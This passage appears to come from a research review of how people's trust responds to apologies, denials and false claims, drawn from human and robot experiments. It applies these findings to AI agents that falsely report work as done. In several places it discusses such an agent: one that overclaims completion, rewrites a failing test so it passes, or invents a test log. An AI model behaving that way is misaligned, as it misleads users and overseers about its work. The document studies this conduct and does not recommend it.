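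The invented example shows the same pattern. An honest report lowers the belief that the machine is dishonest by 8 points when it comes straight after the lie, but by less than 3 when that belief is still at 10%. A user who has caught one false report may therefore be suspicious but unsure, and open to further evidence.

### The accountant who apologised or denied it

Kim and colleagues used the case of the accountant and her incorrect tax return to test what follows from the 1979 model. In their first study, 200 business students played a manager hiring for a senior tax post. They read the transcript of a job interview and watched the tape. Near the end, the recruiter mentions an allegation from the applicant's former employer that she filed the return incorrectly. In some versions the allegation is that she did not know the tax code, and in others that she did it on purpose. The applicant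 then either apologises, accepting responsibility and promising that it won't happen again, or denies the allegation and blames office politics. Each student saw one of the four versions, chosen at random.

An apology admits guilt and promises improvement. Kim and colleagues expected an apology to work better than a denial after an honest mistake, because the guilt should reveal little and the promise should be believable. They expected the reverse after deliberate misconduct, when the guilt should be damning and the promise worth little. Ratings of the applicant's integrity on a seven-point scale followed this pattern. When she was accused of not knowing the tax code, she scored 5.32 after apologising and 4.27 after denying it. When she was accused of deliberate misfiling, she scored 2.73 after apologising and 4.39 after denying it.

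Statisticians call this an interaction. In the first study, its standardised coefficient (0 would mean no interaction) was 0.44 for perceived integrity, 0.20 for the students' willingness to hire her and 0.14 for the responsibilities they would give her. The study found no reliable interaction for perceived competence or for willingness to risk, which includes giving her a critical task without being able to monitor her. Of the five measures, willingness to risk is the closest to trust in the sense of being willing to be vulnerable, so the first study showed an effect on judgments of character but did not show one on trust itself. The larger second study did find an interaction for willingness to risk (0.19).

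### The denial that turned out to be false

Participants in the first study never learned whether the allegation was true, so they did not catch the applicant lying. In the second study, 444 students watched the same tapes and then read a memo saying that the state accountancy board had investigated and found her either guilty or innocent. Students who read that she was guilty trusted her less if she had denied the allegation than if she had apologized, for both kinds of allegation.

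The comparison most relevant to an overclaim is between students who heard her apologise for the mistake and students who heard her deny it. Both groups then learned that she really had made it through ignorance of the tax code.

| Rating out of 7, guilty of an honest mistake | After an apology | After a false denial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | 4.30 | 4.10 | 0.20 |
| Perceived integrity | 4.60 | 2.62 | 1.98 |
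| Willingness to risk | 3.19 | 2.63 | 0.56 |
| Willingness to hire | 4.21 | 2.85 | 1.36 |
| Job responsibilities | 2.97 | 2.82 | 0.15 |

The false denial took her integrity rating to 2.62. Students who learned that she had misfiled on purpose and apologised for it rated her integrity at 2.63. Lying about an honest mistake damaged her reputation for integrity about as much as cheating on the return, but it hardly affected her reputation for skill.

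Students also became much less willing to hire her, but when told to assume they had hired her anyway, they gave her almost the same responsibilities. The equivalent with an AI agent would be a user who looks for a replacement but meanwhile gives the agent much the same tasks.

This study is the closest human parallel to a discovered overclaim. The underlying failure is the same in both groups and has an innocent cause, but one group hears the truth about it and the other hears a denial that evidence later contradicts. The design also avoids the problem of late damage, because both groups read the board's ruling at the same point and neither has lost any work by relying on the denial.

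An apology is more than an admission, though. The applicant also expressed regret and promised to do better, while an agent that reports one file missing may do neither. She also blamed her former colleagues in the denial, so the 1.98 points reflect the lie, the lack of remorse and the blame. The blame alone can't explain the low rating, because the same denial scored 5.07 for integrity when the board cleared her. But blaming colleagues looks worse when they turn out to be right.

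The timing also differs. Someone had just accused the applicant, which gave her an obvious reason to lie. Users might find an agent's unprompted false claim more brazen, or they might see no motive for it and attribute it to a malfunction.

A false denial did not always lower her integrity rating further. When the board confirmed that she had misfiled on purpose, the rating was 2.72 if she had denied it and 2.63 if she had apologised. The students had already concluded that she was dishonest, so another lie did not change their view of her honesty. They were still less willing to hire her if she had denied it (2.82) than if she had apologised (4.07). Kim and colleagues warn that people in her position have little incentive to confess, since managers penalise false denials of misconduct hardly more than confessions.

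Tone can also help a denial. In *Denial and Empathy* (2019), 240 students read a scenario in which they confront their boss about a breach of integrity the boss had committed. A denial that showed understanding for their anger markedly raised their ratings of the boss's integrity.

An apology that turned out to be false could also reduce trust in the applicant. When she apologised for deliberate misfiling and the board then cleared her, her integrity rating was 3.39, compared with 5.30 when she had denied it. Kim and colleagues think that any mismatch between words and evidence makes people suspicious, even when the evidence is in the speaker's favour.

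### Refusing to answer

An agent can also say nothing about a gap in its work. The closest experiments with people are in *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), which added a third response to the interview. The applicant declines to say whether the allegation is true, explaining that the matter is complicated and should stay between her and her former firm. The researchers expected this response to combine the weaknesses of the other two, because it neither denies guilt nor promises improvement.

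In the first experiment, with 102 graduate students, results differed between measures. When she was accused of lacking knowledge, participants rated her integrity at 4.17 if she refused to answer, about the same as if she denied the accusation (4.21) and lower than if she apologised (4.98). When she was accused of deliberate misfiling, refusing to answer led to a higher integrity rating (3.57) than apologising (2.22) but a lower one than denying it (4.41).

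The second experiment gave 241 students in Singapore a different story. A chief executive persuades his employees to accept a pay cut by promising to give up his own stock payment, and a newspaper later reports that he received the stock anyway. The two versions of the story differed in whether he had known all along that the company could not take the shares back.

When the problem was ignorance, the students rated his integrity at 4.70 after an apology, 3.99 after a denial and 3.60 after a refusal to comment. Their willingness to risk was also lowest after the refusal. When he had known all along, his integrity rating was below 3 after all three responses. The students' median rating for the legitimacy of refusing was slightly above the scale's midpoint, so they penalised a response that many of them did not find improper.

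Ferrin and colleagues explain this with research by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who found that people tend to believe a statement as soon as they understand it and reject it only afterwards, if they have the time and motivation. Someone who hears an allegation therefore starts by believing it, and a refusal to comment gives them no reason to stop. If Gilbert is right, the same tendency should help an agent that overclaims. The user reads that all 15 files are done, believes it, and may never question it, particularly if they delegated the task because they were short of time.

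These experiments have a serious weakness as a parallel to an agent's silence. The applicant and the executive both openly refuse to answer a question, so the listener knows there is something to ask about. A user whose agent hands back the files without mentioning the gap doesn't know that. No one in the experiments learned the truth either, so they can't show how people react when they discover that someone kept quiet. They fit better with the case of a user who asks about the fifteenth file and gets an evasive answer.

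### What the allegations did before anyone replied

Participants gave all these ratings after the applicant or the executive had responded. To measure the damage from the allegation alone, Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 71 other students rated the applicant immediately before and after hearing it.

| Fall in rating, on a seven-point scale | Allegation of ignorance | Allegation of deliberate misfiling |
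|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | 2.96 | 1.89 |
| Perceived integrity | 1.81 | 2.97 |
| Willingness to risk | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Willingness to hire | 2.02 | 2.84 |
| Job responsibilities | 1.52 | 1.81 |

Each allegation lowered both competence and integrity ratings. Kim and colleagues suggest that stopping the tape right after the allegation may have left students wondering what else would come out. Whatever the reason, the "competence" and "integrity" conditions each involved both kinds of violation, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either kind. Researchers who adapt this design to robots face the same problem.

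The pilot also fits poorly with the idea that people learn little from a failure. The allegation of ignorance lowered perceived competence by as much as the allegation of misconduct lowered perceived integrity, and the two allegations reduced willingness to risk by the same amount. In Ferrin and colleagues' own pilot, with 36 students, willingness to risk fell more after the allegation of misconduct (by 1.40) than after the allegation of ignorance (by 0.83), but the groups were too small to settle the question.

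The falls may have been equal partly because the recruiter told the students why the tax return was wrong, citing inadequate knowledge in one version and intent in the other. The students therefore did not have to infer the cause, which is the step the 1979 model describes. A user who finds a missing file has to infer the cause.

Compared with the pilot ratings, an apology for ignorance restored about 64% of the lost competence rating, while an apology for deliberate misfiling restored only about 20% of the lost integrity rating. These percentages are rough because they compare different groups of students, but they suggest that the two violations differed more in how much an apology could repair than in how much damage they initially did. However, *Denial and Empathy* cites a 2010 study by Tsai and colleagues in which trust fell further after integrity violations than after competence violations.

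The participants were students judging a stranger or a fictional executive, and nothing they owned or had made was at risk. In the accountant studies, they knew the applicant only from a ten-minute tape. If integrity matters most early in a relationship, as Mayer and colleagues proposed, such studies should exaggerate the effect of a lie. But in Kim and colleagues' second study, 26% of the students wrongly answered at least one of four questions about the allegation, the response and the ruling, and these misunderstandings may have made the differences between groups look smaller. The students also gave their ratings straight after reading the ruling, so the results can't show whether the loss of trust from a false denial lasts.

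## Whether people see a machine's false report as dishonest

The accountant who falsely denied her mistake lost almost two points of perceived integrity because the students thought she was lying. Users can interpret a machine's false report as either dishonesty or a malfunction. They may think the agent had registered that the fifteenth file was unchanged and reported success anyway. Or they may think its reporting malfunctioned, as its file editing had, which would make the false report a second fault rather than a lie.

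Whether users see a false report as a malfunction or as dishonesty affects how far their distrust spreads. A driver whose fuel gauge shows full when the tank is empty stops relying on the gauge, but has no reason to doubt the brakes. If the driver learns that a mechanic lied about the gauge, everything else on the mechanic's invoice becomes doubtful too. Users who see a malfunction might therefore start checking one kind of report, while users who see dishonesty might doubt everything the agent tells them.

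### A robot at the reception desk

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested whether people apply the idea of lying to robots. He analysed answers from 333 people in the United States who had read a short story about Ken, the receptionist at a London hotel. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that Ken was an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. A guest asks to see the manager, Mary. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, but tells the guest she is not in the hotel. The statement is false in one version, where Mary is in her office, and happens to be true in the other, where she has just gone out.

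When the statement was false, 92% of readers said that the speaker had lied, whether it was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said so of the human and 64% of the robot, a difference that could be due to chance. In every version, about three-quarters of readers or more thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest. They also blamed the robot about as much as the human. Kneer concludes that, in this setting, people apply the ordinary concept of lying to machines as they do to one another.

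The result shows that people are willing to call a robot's statement a lie once they know what the robot "thinks". Kneer's participants knew that Ken believed Mary was in her office, but a user who finds that a file is missing doesn't know what the machine believed. Kneer did not test how people judge what a machine knew when nobody tells them, and the two readings differ on that judgment.

In Kneer's results, about 10 percentage points more readers saw a lie than saw an intention to deceive when Ken's statement was false. Kneer mentions a reviewer's suggestion that the difference comes from readers who saw an "indifferent lie", told by someone who doesn't much care whether the listener is deceived. A user might take a similar view of an agent that reports "all 15 files are done" without having checked.

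Judgments of wrongdoing depend heavily on what people think the machine knew. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer compared judgments of artificial agents, humans and groups. The type of agent had no reliable overall effect on how wrong people thought an act was. The agent's knowledge had a large effect (partial eta squared 0.189, where 0 means no effect), about ten times that of the outcome (0.018). Two users who lose the same file could therefore judge the agent very differently if only one of them thinks it knew.

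People are also inconsistent about whether machines have minds. Kneer cites a 2019 study by Banks, in which people reasoned about robots' mental states much as they did about humans', but were unwilling to say that the robots had minds when asked directly. He also cites his own work, in which people accepted a machine's painting as art but did not accept that the machine had wanted to paint it. A user might therefore complain that an agent lied, but describe it as "just software" on a questionnaire.

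### A false result and a changed move

An experiment with a robot in the room gave a less clear answer than Kneer's story. Hart published it with Short, Vu and Scassellati in 2010 as *No Fair!!*, and summarises it in his lecture slides for *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. Participants played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a humanoid robot that a researcher secretly controlled. In the control group, the robot played fairly. In a second group, it declared itself the winner of three rounds that it had lost or tied. In a third group, it made the same false claims and also changed its hand to the winning sign.

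Participants saw the robot's false announcement as a malfunction but its changed hand as cheating. They also engaged more with the robot that changed its hand and credited it with more agency, meaning they saw its behaviour as coming from its own thoughts or wishes. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports the conclusion by Short's team that cheating implied a desire to win.

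Participants attributed the announcement to a fault even though it was a plain overclaim, which counts against the idea that people see a machine's false report as dishonest. But they could see both hands, so the announcement could not have fooled them, and it made more sense as a misread hand than as a lie. A false report about a file is different because a user who hasn't looked at the file can believe it.

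*Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in Short's two cheating groups rated the interaction as less fair and less honest than the control group did. It seems that someone can explain a false statement as a malfunction and still give a low score for honesty. A fall in a machine's honesty rating is therefore weak evidence that users think it lied.

The changed hand was probably more incriminating because it is hard to explain as an accident. The robot had to detect that it was losing and switch to the one sign that would win. A later experiment by Litoiu and colleagues (also summarised by Yasuda and colleagues) supports this explanation. Their robot changed its move to win, to lose, or to turn either a win or a loss into a tie. Participants were more likely to treat it as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition, although it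 broke the rules in all of them.

Errors that always favour the machine look deliberate, because a random fault should sometimes work against it. Overclaims always favour the machine, but a user who has caught only one can't see a pattern. The closest counterpart to the changed hand might be an agent that rewrites a failing test so that it passes, then reports success. If the comparison holds, users should be more likely to call that dishonest than a false "all done" with no tampering behind it.

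Yasuda and colleagues tested whether any rude behaviour would make a robot seem like an agent. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot. In two rounds that it was losing, the robot, depending on the group, changed its hand to win, swore, insulted the player or, in the control group, stretched its hand. Players in the cheating group spoke 35% of their words in those two rounds, compared with 6.5% in the control group, which is about the share expected if players talked equally in every round. Players reacted to swearing and insults mostly with amusement, while cheating caused more anger, confusion and surprise.

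In their written answers, players whose robot cheated described it as having beliefs, intentions or desires more often than the control group did, but not reliably more often than players whose robot swore or insulted them, perhaps because each group had only 20 people. The robot in this experiment always cheated by changing its hand, so the result doesn't show how people would react to a false announcement alone.

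### False reports about things the other side cannot see

Ullman and colleagues studied a form of cheating closer to an agent's false report. They compared 179 people's reactions to videos of Battleship, a board game in which each player's ships are hidden from the opponent. A human or robot player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the opponent's hit a miss, which the opponent could not check. Each participant also watched the same player behave honestly.

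| Average rating out of 7 | Human, honest | Human, cheating | Robot, honest | Robot, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |

The trustworthiness score, an average of ratings for fairness, honesty and trustworthiness, fell by 3.50 points for the human and 3.27 for the robot, which is not a reliable difference. Cheating raised ratings of how intentionally each had acted by 0.79 points for the human and 0.38 for the robot, though that difference may be due to chance. Ullman and colleagues suggest that people held the robot less accountable. The robot lost almost as much trustworthiness as the human, even though participants may have been less sure that it meant to cheat.

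The viewers could see the ship move, which makes the cheating much more obvious than a missing file. They were also bystanders who lost nothing. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which forty students searched for items in a scavenger hunt and a robot called Robovie misreported how many they had found, which cost them a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% said it was at least somewhat morally accountable, though less than a human and more than a vending machine.

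Many people judged Robovie's false statement in moral terms, unlike the one in rock-paper-scissors. The students knew what they had found, so the statement did not deceive them either. But the two cases differed in how much people lost, and Robovie was also judging the students' work instead of its own. Gurney and colleagues found a link between people's own success and their ratings of a robot's character, which is consistent with loss affecting the judgment. A user may be more likely to call a false report a lie instead of a glitch if the missing file makes them miss a deadline.

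### Agency does not settle the question

The evidence is mixed on whether people more readily call a machine's false reports dishonest when they see more agency in it. Frazier, McCurry and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots*, showed 122 people a 30-second video of a wheeled robot. The robot either joined a queue and entered a lift politely, or it pushed into the queue or crowded someone in the lift. Participants then rated the robot's agency and completed a version of Ullman and Malle's trust questionnaire.

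Moral trust averaged 5.07 for the polite robot and 3.25 for the rude one, and performance trust averaged 5.71 and 4.61. Rudeness therefore lowered both kinds of trust, but moral trust fell more. The statistics imply that only 115 of the 122 participants had a usable moral-trust score, compared with 120 for performance trust. Some of those without a moral-trust score may have decided that words such as "ethical" do not fit a robot.

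The rude robot also seemed less intentional (5.41 against 6.14) and less aware of what it was doing (4.88 against 5.83). This is the opposite of what happened with the cheating robots. Frazier and colleagues cite Yasuda's experiment as agreeing with theirs, but in Yasuda's, cheating raised perceived agency above the control group's level. One possible explanation is that a robot that pushes into a queue may not have detected the people in it, whereas a robot that changes its hand to win seems to have a goal. Users could see an AI agent's unprompted false report as a mistake or as deliberate, depending on whether they recognize what the agent stood to gain.

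Across both groups, people who saw more agency in the robot had more moral trust in it (a correlation of 0.24) and more performance trust (0.34). Frazier and colleagues take this as evidence that perceived agency increases trust. But the polite robot scored higher on both agency and trust, so pooling the two groups would produce some correlation even if agency and trust didn't affect each other. These figures also don't show whether seeing agency in a machine protects or damages its reputation after someone catches it in a false statement.

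A user who thinks an agent has beliefs may still not think it lied. Datteri (2026) argues that people may attribute mental states to a robot while also believing that it can act irrationally. A user might then think that the agent "believed", for no good reason, that all 15 files were done. This third interpretation, between malfunction and lie, resembles how people think of a confused colleague.

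Zhang (2021), in *Sorry, It Was My Fault*, questioned whether people sort a robot's failures into competence and integrity, given that they tend to see robots as mindless. She borrowed three categories from programming errors (logic, semantic and syntax failures) and combined each with one of four responses: an apology in which the robot blames itself, an apology that blames something else, a denial, or no attempt to repair trust. She concluded from 743 observations in an online experiment that the distinction between competence and integrity violations is less clear for machines than for people.

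A larger experiment with 1,027 observations, published in 2023, used the same categories and responses. Logic failures damaged trust the most, and the apology in which the robot blamed itself worked best. The effects of the responses did not depend on the type of failure in the way research on people would predict. Participants also trusted the robot's competence more if they thought they had shared control of the situation with it.

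If people made the same distinction for robots as for the accountant, denial should have worked better for some failures and apology for others, as they did in her case. But all three categories describe failures of performance, so the result may mean that people don't think of machines in terms of integrity, or only that none of these failures was plainly dishonest.

### Users who expect errors

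The same false report may lead new and experienced users to different conclusions. The earlier invented example assumed that honest agents misreport only 2% of the time, so one false report raised the belief that an agent is dishonest from 10% to 62.5%. Suppose instead that the user thinks a normal, honest system misreports 20% of the time, and leave the other numbers alone. The odds of dishonesty after one false report are then

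$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.30}{0.20}=\frac{1}{6},$$

which is a probability of 14.3%. A second false report raises it to 20%, and the user has to catch six before dishonesty seems more likely than not. If the user thinks that normal systems misreport 30% of the time, as often as dishonest ones, catching a false report does not change the belief at all.

People who use language models have often seen them state wrong things fluently and confidently. If they consider this normal, they should mostly treat a false "all done" as another familiar error. Their moral trust should fall only a little with each discovery, because they had little trust to begin with. Someone who expects one report in five to be wrong, for example, will already be checking the agent's reports.

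The heavy users in Mittal and colleagues' survey rated failures they had experienced as less serious than failures they had only read about. This fits the prediction, although the gap has other explanations. The prediction also makes older experiments harder to apply, because Short's participants in 2010 and Kneer's in 2021 answered before chatbots were in everyday use. People today may be more likely to attribute a false statement to ordinary error, or they may be more likely to see chatbots as capable of lying because they have talked with them at length.

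Discovering a false report can also change how often a user expects agents to misreport. Someone who assumed that agents misreport 2% of the time may conclude from one bad experience that they all do it far more often. That user then trusts every agent's reports less without thinking that any of them is dishonest. In an experiment with a single agent, this would look the same as a loss of trust in that agent alone. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking participants about a second, unrelated agent.

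Experienced users may not excuse every kind of false report. Suppose a user expects normal agents to misreport often, but to back up a false report with an invented test log only 1% of the time, and expects dishonest agents to do so 10% of the time. Finding one invented log then raises the user's estimate of the chance that the agent is dishonest from 10% to about 53%. The user might excuse a false "all done" and still react strongly to made-up evidence, much as participants excused the robot's false announcement but did not excuse it for changing its hand.

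### Whether a machine has any integrity to violate

A sceptic could argue that it is a mistake to see a machine's false report as dishonest, however many people do. A program that generates text may have no principles to follow, in which case a false report is just a bad output, like a wrong sum from a faulty calculator. On this view, a fall in moral trust reflects only confusion about what machines are, and researchers should measure performance trust alone.

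Kneer answers that people's everyday psychology determines how they judge and treat robots, whatever demanding philosophical accounts of intention imply. The kind of violation depends on how the user explains the act, so the machine need not really have principles. Zhang cites the long line of research known as "computers are social actors", which holds that people apply social norms to things they know are machines. This answer covers only the people who react that way. About a third of the students did not hold Robovie even somewhat accountable, and the sceptic may be right about them.

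People who don't see a machine's false report as dishonest still have reason to lose more trust after one than after an admitted failure. Reporting is part of an agent's job, so an agent that misses a file and then misreports it has failed at two tasks, while one that admits the gap has failed at one. Zhang notes that earlier research found performance to be the main predictor of trust in robots, so the second failure could reduce trust further. An experiment that found this difference would show that the report mattered, but not that users thought it dishonest, unless the researchers also asked them why they thought it was false.

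Other users still judge the deception morally, but they blame people for it. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study in which 498 participants each read about a robot that either lied, hid an ability or internal state it had, or suggested one it lacked. They disapproved most of the robot that hid an ability or state. When they found a deception unacceptable, they often blamed the robot's developers or owners. Each kind of deception appeared in a different story, so the ranking may depend partly on other details of the stories.

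Blaming the developer avoids the sceptic's objection, because a company can have principles and break them. It may also be fair, because if Smyth and colleagues are right that training rewards reports that merely look successful, the company created the conditions for the false report, even if nobody there intended it. A developer that knows its agents overclaim and sells them without a warning can more clearly be called dishonest than the agent can.

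Kneer reports that, in other experiments he ran with Stuart, people judged humans less harshly for harm done through a robot when they could also blame the robot. A company might therefore escape some of the blame for its agent's false reports if the agent seems to have a mind of its own.

Questionnaires that cover only the machine would miss a loss of trust in its maker. A user who blames the company may answer "does not fit" on the agent's sincerity, score its skill the same as before, and still move the work to a competitor. A user who thinks all language models misreport has no such reason to switch, and may stay with the same agent and check its files.

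## How much trust machines lose after each kind of violation

To compare competence and integrity violations by machines, experimenters keep the participants' loss the same and vary only the reason for it. For example, a robot teammate either finds no coins or finds some and keeps them. The machines in these experiments are robots playing games, so they don't report on work a user has delegated to them. In some versions, though, the robot denies a failure that the participant has just seen, which is close to a discovered false report.

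### Equal losses with different causes

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, in *I Don't Believe You* (2019), had 82 people each play ten one-minute rounds of a tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Both players scored points by shooting asteroids. In some rounds a player received a bonus, which could either blast all the asteroids on the screen or freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant, then did so anyway. For half the participants it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button (the competence version), and for the other half it celebrated (the integrity version). After the round it either apologised or denied having pressed the button, which made four groups of about 20 people.

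*Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, used a cooperative game. The 217 people in the analysis played online with a robot they saw only as a picture. In each of seven rounds, the participant and the robot searched separate parts of a maze for gold coins. Each then chose whether to put their coins into a team score or keep them, without seeing the other's choice. The team score offered the larger bonus but grew only if both contributed coins.

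For three rounds, the robot found coins and shared them. In the last four rounds, the inept robot chose to share but had found no coins, while the selfish robot found three to five coins a round and kept them all, so the team gained nothing in either case. After each failure, the robot apologized, denied it, explained it, offered compensation or stayed silent, depending on the group.

*Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) used real money. Its 44 participants started with $50 and, in each of five rounds, lent a partner between $1 and $13. The partner, either a robot or a person, ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes that earned money, then decided how much to send back.

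In the third and fourth rounds, the partner sent back too little. The shortfall was the same for everyone, but its cause differed across three groups. Some participants saw the partner run into buildings and miss the boxes, a violation of ability. Others saw it collect mostly red boxes, which paid only the runner, a violation of benevolence. For the rest, it ran as well as before but returned less than it had promised without giving a reason, a violation of integrity.

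In a second Utrecht experiment, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (2025, *Would You Trust Me Now?*) had people play cooperative games with a Pepper robot in a laboratory. The robot either played badly or cheated, according to Melot Chesnel's 2024 thesis of the same title, and then apologised, denied the failure or offered compensation.

### Ratings of honesty and skill

In both Utrecht experiments, the integrity violation damaged moral trust more than the competence violation did. Across the five kinds of response, moral trust on Nagy's seven-point scales averaged about 2.5 for the selfish robot and 4.0 for the inept one. Performance trust averaged 3.8 for the selfish robot and 3.6 for the inept one, a difference that could be due to chance.

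People filled in those scales only after the game, so the scores don't show how far trust fell. Shorter ratings after each round do show this. In the first three rounds, people rated the robot's honesty close to the maximum of 7. In the groups whose robot stayed silent about its failures, the honesty rating in the fourth round was 5.86 if the robot had found nothing and 3.00 if it had kept its coins. By the last round, the ratings were 5.14 and 2.54. Most of the drop for the robot that kept its coins came after a single selfish act, as the idea of diagnosticity predicts, and that act lowered its honesty rating more than four rounds of finding nothing did.

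Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf also found that performance trust fell more after bad play than after cheating. Nagy did not find this. The questionnaire may explain the difference, because its measure of performance trust combines words about skill with words about reliability, and in Nagy's silent groups the ratings for these moved in opposite directions.

| Average rating out of 7, silent robot | Found no coins | Kept its coins |
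|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.90 | 5.05 |
| Reliable | 3.61 | 3.26 |
| Ethical | 4.00 | 3.10 |
| Transparent | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Benevolent | 3.70 | 2.91 |

Only the difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. Participants could see that the selfish robot was good at finding coins, but they could not count on getting any from it. Users might judge an agent that overclaims in the same way, as a skilled programmer whose work they can't rely on. A single score for performance trust would average their opinions of its skill and its reliability, and show little change.

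The overall trust score, which hides even more, averaged 3.81 for the silent robot that found nothing and 3.62 for the silent robot that kept its coins. That difference is not reliable. Nagy designed these two groups to repeat an earlier experiment by Robinette and colleagues, in which selfishness reduced overall trust more than ineptitude did. With only about 50 people, the repetition is weak evidence against that result.

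Which violation reduces trust more overall also depends on how much weight the score gives each kind of trust. Nagy's overall score weights moral trust and performance trust equally, so the selfish robot's reputation for skill made up for much of its reputation for selfishness. A questionnaire with more questions about honesty would have put the selfish robot further behind.

Ratings in the trust game followed a different pattern. Clumsy running lowered ratings of the partner's ability more than the other two violations did. Integrity ratings fell after all three, and Alarcon and colleagues found no reliable evidence that they fell further after a broken promise than after clumsy running. The accountant's alleged ignorance of the tax code had also lowered her integrity ratings, so an apparent lack of skill can lower integrity ratings for people as well as robots.

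### Retaliation, cooperation and loans

Participants in the shooting game received their own bonuses in rounds four, six and nine. Freezing the robot, Echo, was usually a poor way to win, earning them about 58 points on average, compared with 90 for blasting the asteroids. Even so, in the round after the robot broke its promise, 45.0% of participants whose robot had celebrated froze it, compared with 21.4% of those whose robot said it had pressed the wrong button.

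Denial made about as much difference as celebration. Of the people who heard Echo deny pressing the button, 43.9% froze it, compared with 22.0% of those who heard it apologise. Retaliation was most common (60%) when Echo had celebrated and then denied pressing the button, and least common (14.3%) when it had blamed the wrong button and apologised.

The gap between the celebration and wrong-button versions disappeared in the second and third choices. Over all three choices, people froze Echo 27.5% of the time in the celebration version and 21.4% in the wrong-button version. Given the figures for the first choice, the rates for the later two must have been about 19% and 21%.

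People can stop freezing an opponent without trusting it any more than before, because freezing is a punishment and they may only want to get even once. Twelve participants froze Echo at their first opportunity and never again. Most people explained their choices as strategy, but many of those who froze Echo at the first opportunity also mentioned retaliation, including one who wanted to get back at it for lying.

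The choices in Nagy's game are closer to trust as accepting vulnerability, because anyone who put coins into the team score could end up with nothing. Among people with a silent robot, the share who kept their coins rose to 61% by the last round if the robot was selfish, but only to 22% if it was inept. Nagy found no reliable difference between these groups, but the test compared two lists of seven percentages, one per round, including rounds before the robot had failed.

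In the last round, the count was 17 of 28 people with the selfish robot and 5 of 23 with the inept one. A gap that large would come up only about once in a hundred experiments if the kind of violation made no difference. This check is only suggestive, because it uses a round picked after seeing the results. But people also told Nagy they were less willing to work with the selfish robot again. Their answers averaged 2.6 out of 7, reliably lower than the 3.8 for the inept robot.

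A participant who expected either robot to keep behaving the same way had no reason to contribute, because neither would have added a coin in the next round. Those who kept contributing alongside the inept robot may have hoped that its luck would improve. They seem to have had less hope that the selfish robot would start contributing.

Lenders in the trust game reduced their loans as the rounds went on, and the reduction did not reliably depend on whether the partner had run badly, collected red boxes or broken its promise. After the violations, they lent more to a robot than to a person. Alarcon and colleagues had expected the opposite for two of the three violations, reasoning that people think machines should not make errors and so punish them more when they do.

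### A mistake denied and a mistake admitted

These experiments come closest to testing an overclaim when they compare the two groups whose robot said it had hit the wrong button. Both groups suffered the same harm at the same moment and heard the same innocent explanation. At the end of the round, Echo took the blame with one group, apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. It told the other group "I didn't push the button to immobilize you", although it had admitted pressing the button within the previous minute or so.

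After the game, trust in Echo averaged 3.54 out of 7 in the group that heard the apology and 2.73 in the group that heard the denial. The gap of 0.81 points is 0.89 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which is large for a psychology experiment. When Echo celebrated the harm and then apologised, trust averaged 2.88, which is 0.66 points below the figure for a mistake with an apology. Denying an honest mistake therefore seems to have reduced trust in Echo at least as much as breaking its promise with apparent pleasure.

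Nobody in either group lost anything by believing the denial, so the comparison avoids the problem of late damage but leaves out much of what makes an overclaim harmful. Echo was also an opponent excusing itself for an attack, and people may expect more honesty from an agent working for them.

As with the accountant, some of the gap may be due to the regret and the promise in the apology. Sebo and colleagues couldn't measure how much, because they had no group that heard Echo admit the mistake and say nothing else. They also had no group in which Echo kept its promise, so their figures can't show how much trust Echo lost in total.

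Nagy's experiment did not reproduce the gap. When the robot had found no coins, moral trust averaged 3.75 after it denied being at fault and 3.76 after it apologised. Performance trust was, if anything, slightly higher after the denial (3.65 compared with 3.29).

Differences between the two denials could account for this. Echo contradicted its own words. The inept robot in the maze claimed that it had contributed to the team score, which was true in a sense, because it had chosen to share its score, even though that score was zero. The apologies also differ. Echo apologised once and chose the harmless bonus when it next had the chance. Nagy's robot apologised after each of four failures, so its later apologies were probably not very convincing.

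The selfish robot's denial was more plainly false. It claimed to have contributed to the team just after the screen had shown it keeping its coins, so this is a false claim of success that the user catches at once. Moral trust averaged 2.45 after the denial, 3.09 when the selfish robot stayed silent and 1.90 when it apologised. None of these differences is reliable, but they don't support the idea that people punish the false claim more than the admission.

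One of Nagy's exclusion rules may have affected that group in particular. The analysis left out anyone who wrongly answered a question about what the robot had done with its coins in the last two rounds, and someone who believed the denial could easily have answered wrongly. The group lost a third of its members to the various exclusions, compared with 14% of participants overall, so it may under-represent people who believed the denial.

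### What participants counted as the lie

People trusted Echo less after a denial than after an apology, but perhaps not because they thought it dishonest. In Sebo and colleagues' study, participants who agreed more strongly that Echo had lied to them did trust it less (a correlation of −0.56). Those who heard a denial, though, did not on the whole agree more strongly than those who heard an apology.

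A denial probably did not raise agreement because everyone had already heard Echo break a promise. Agreement averaged 5.56 out of 7 across the experiment, which left little room for it to rise. It was highest, at 6.50, when Echo celebrated and then apologised. The apology included the words "I promised I wouldn't, and I did", which reminded people of exactly what Echo had said and done. Agreement averaged only 5.05 when Echo celebrated and then denied it.

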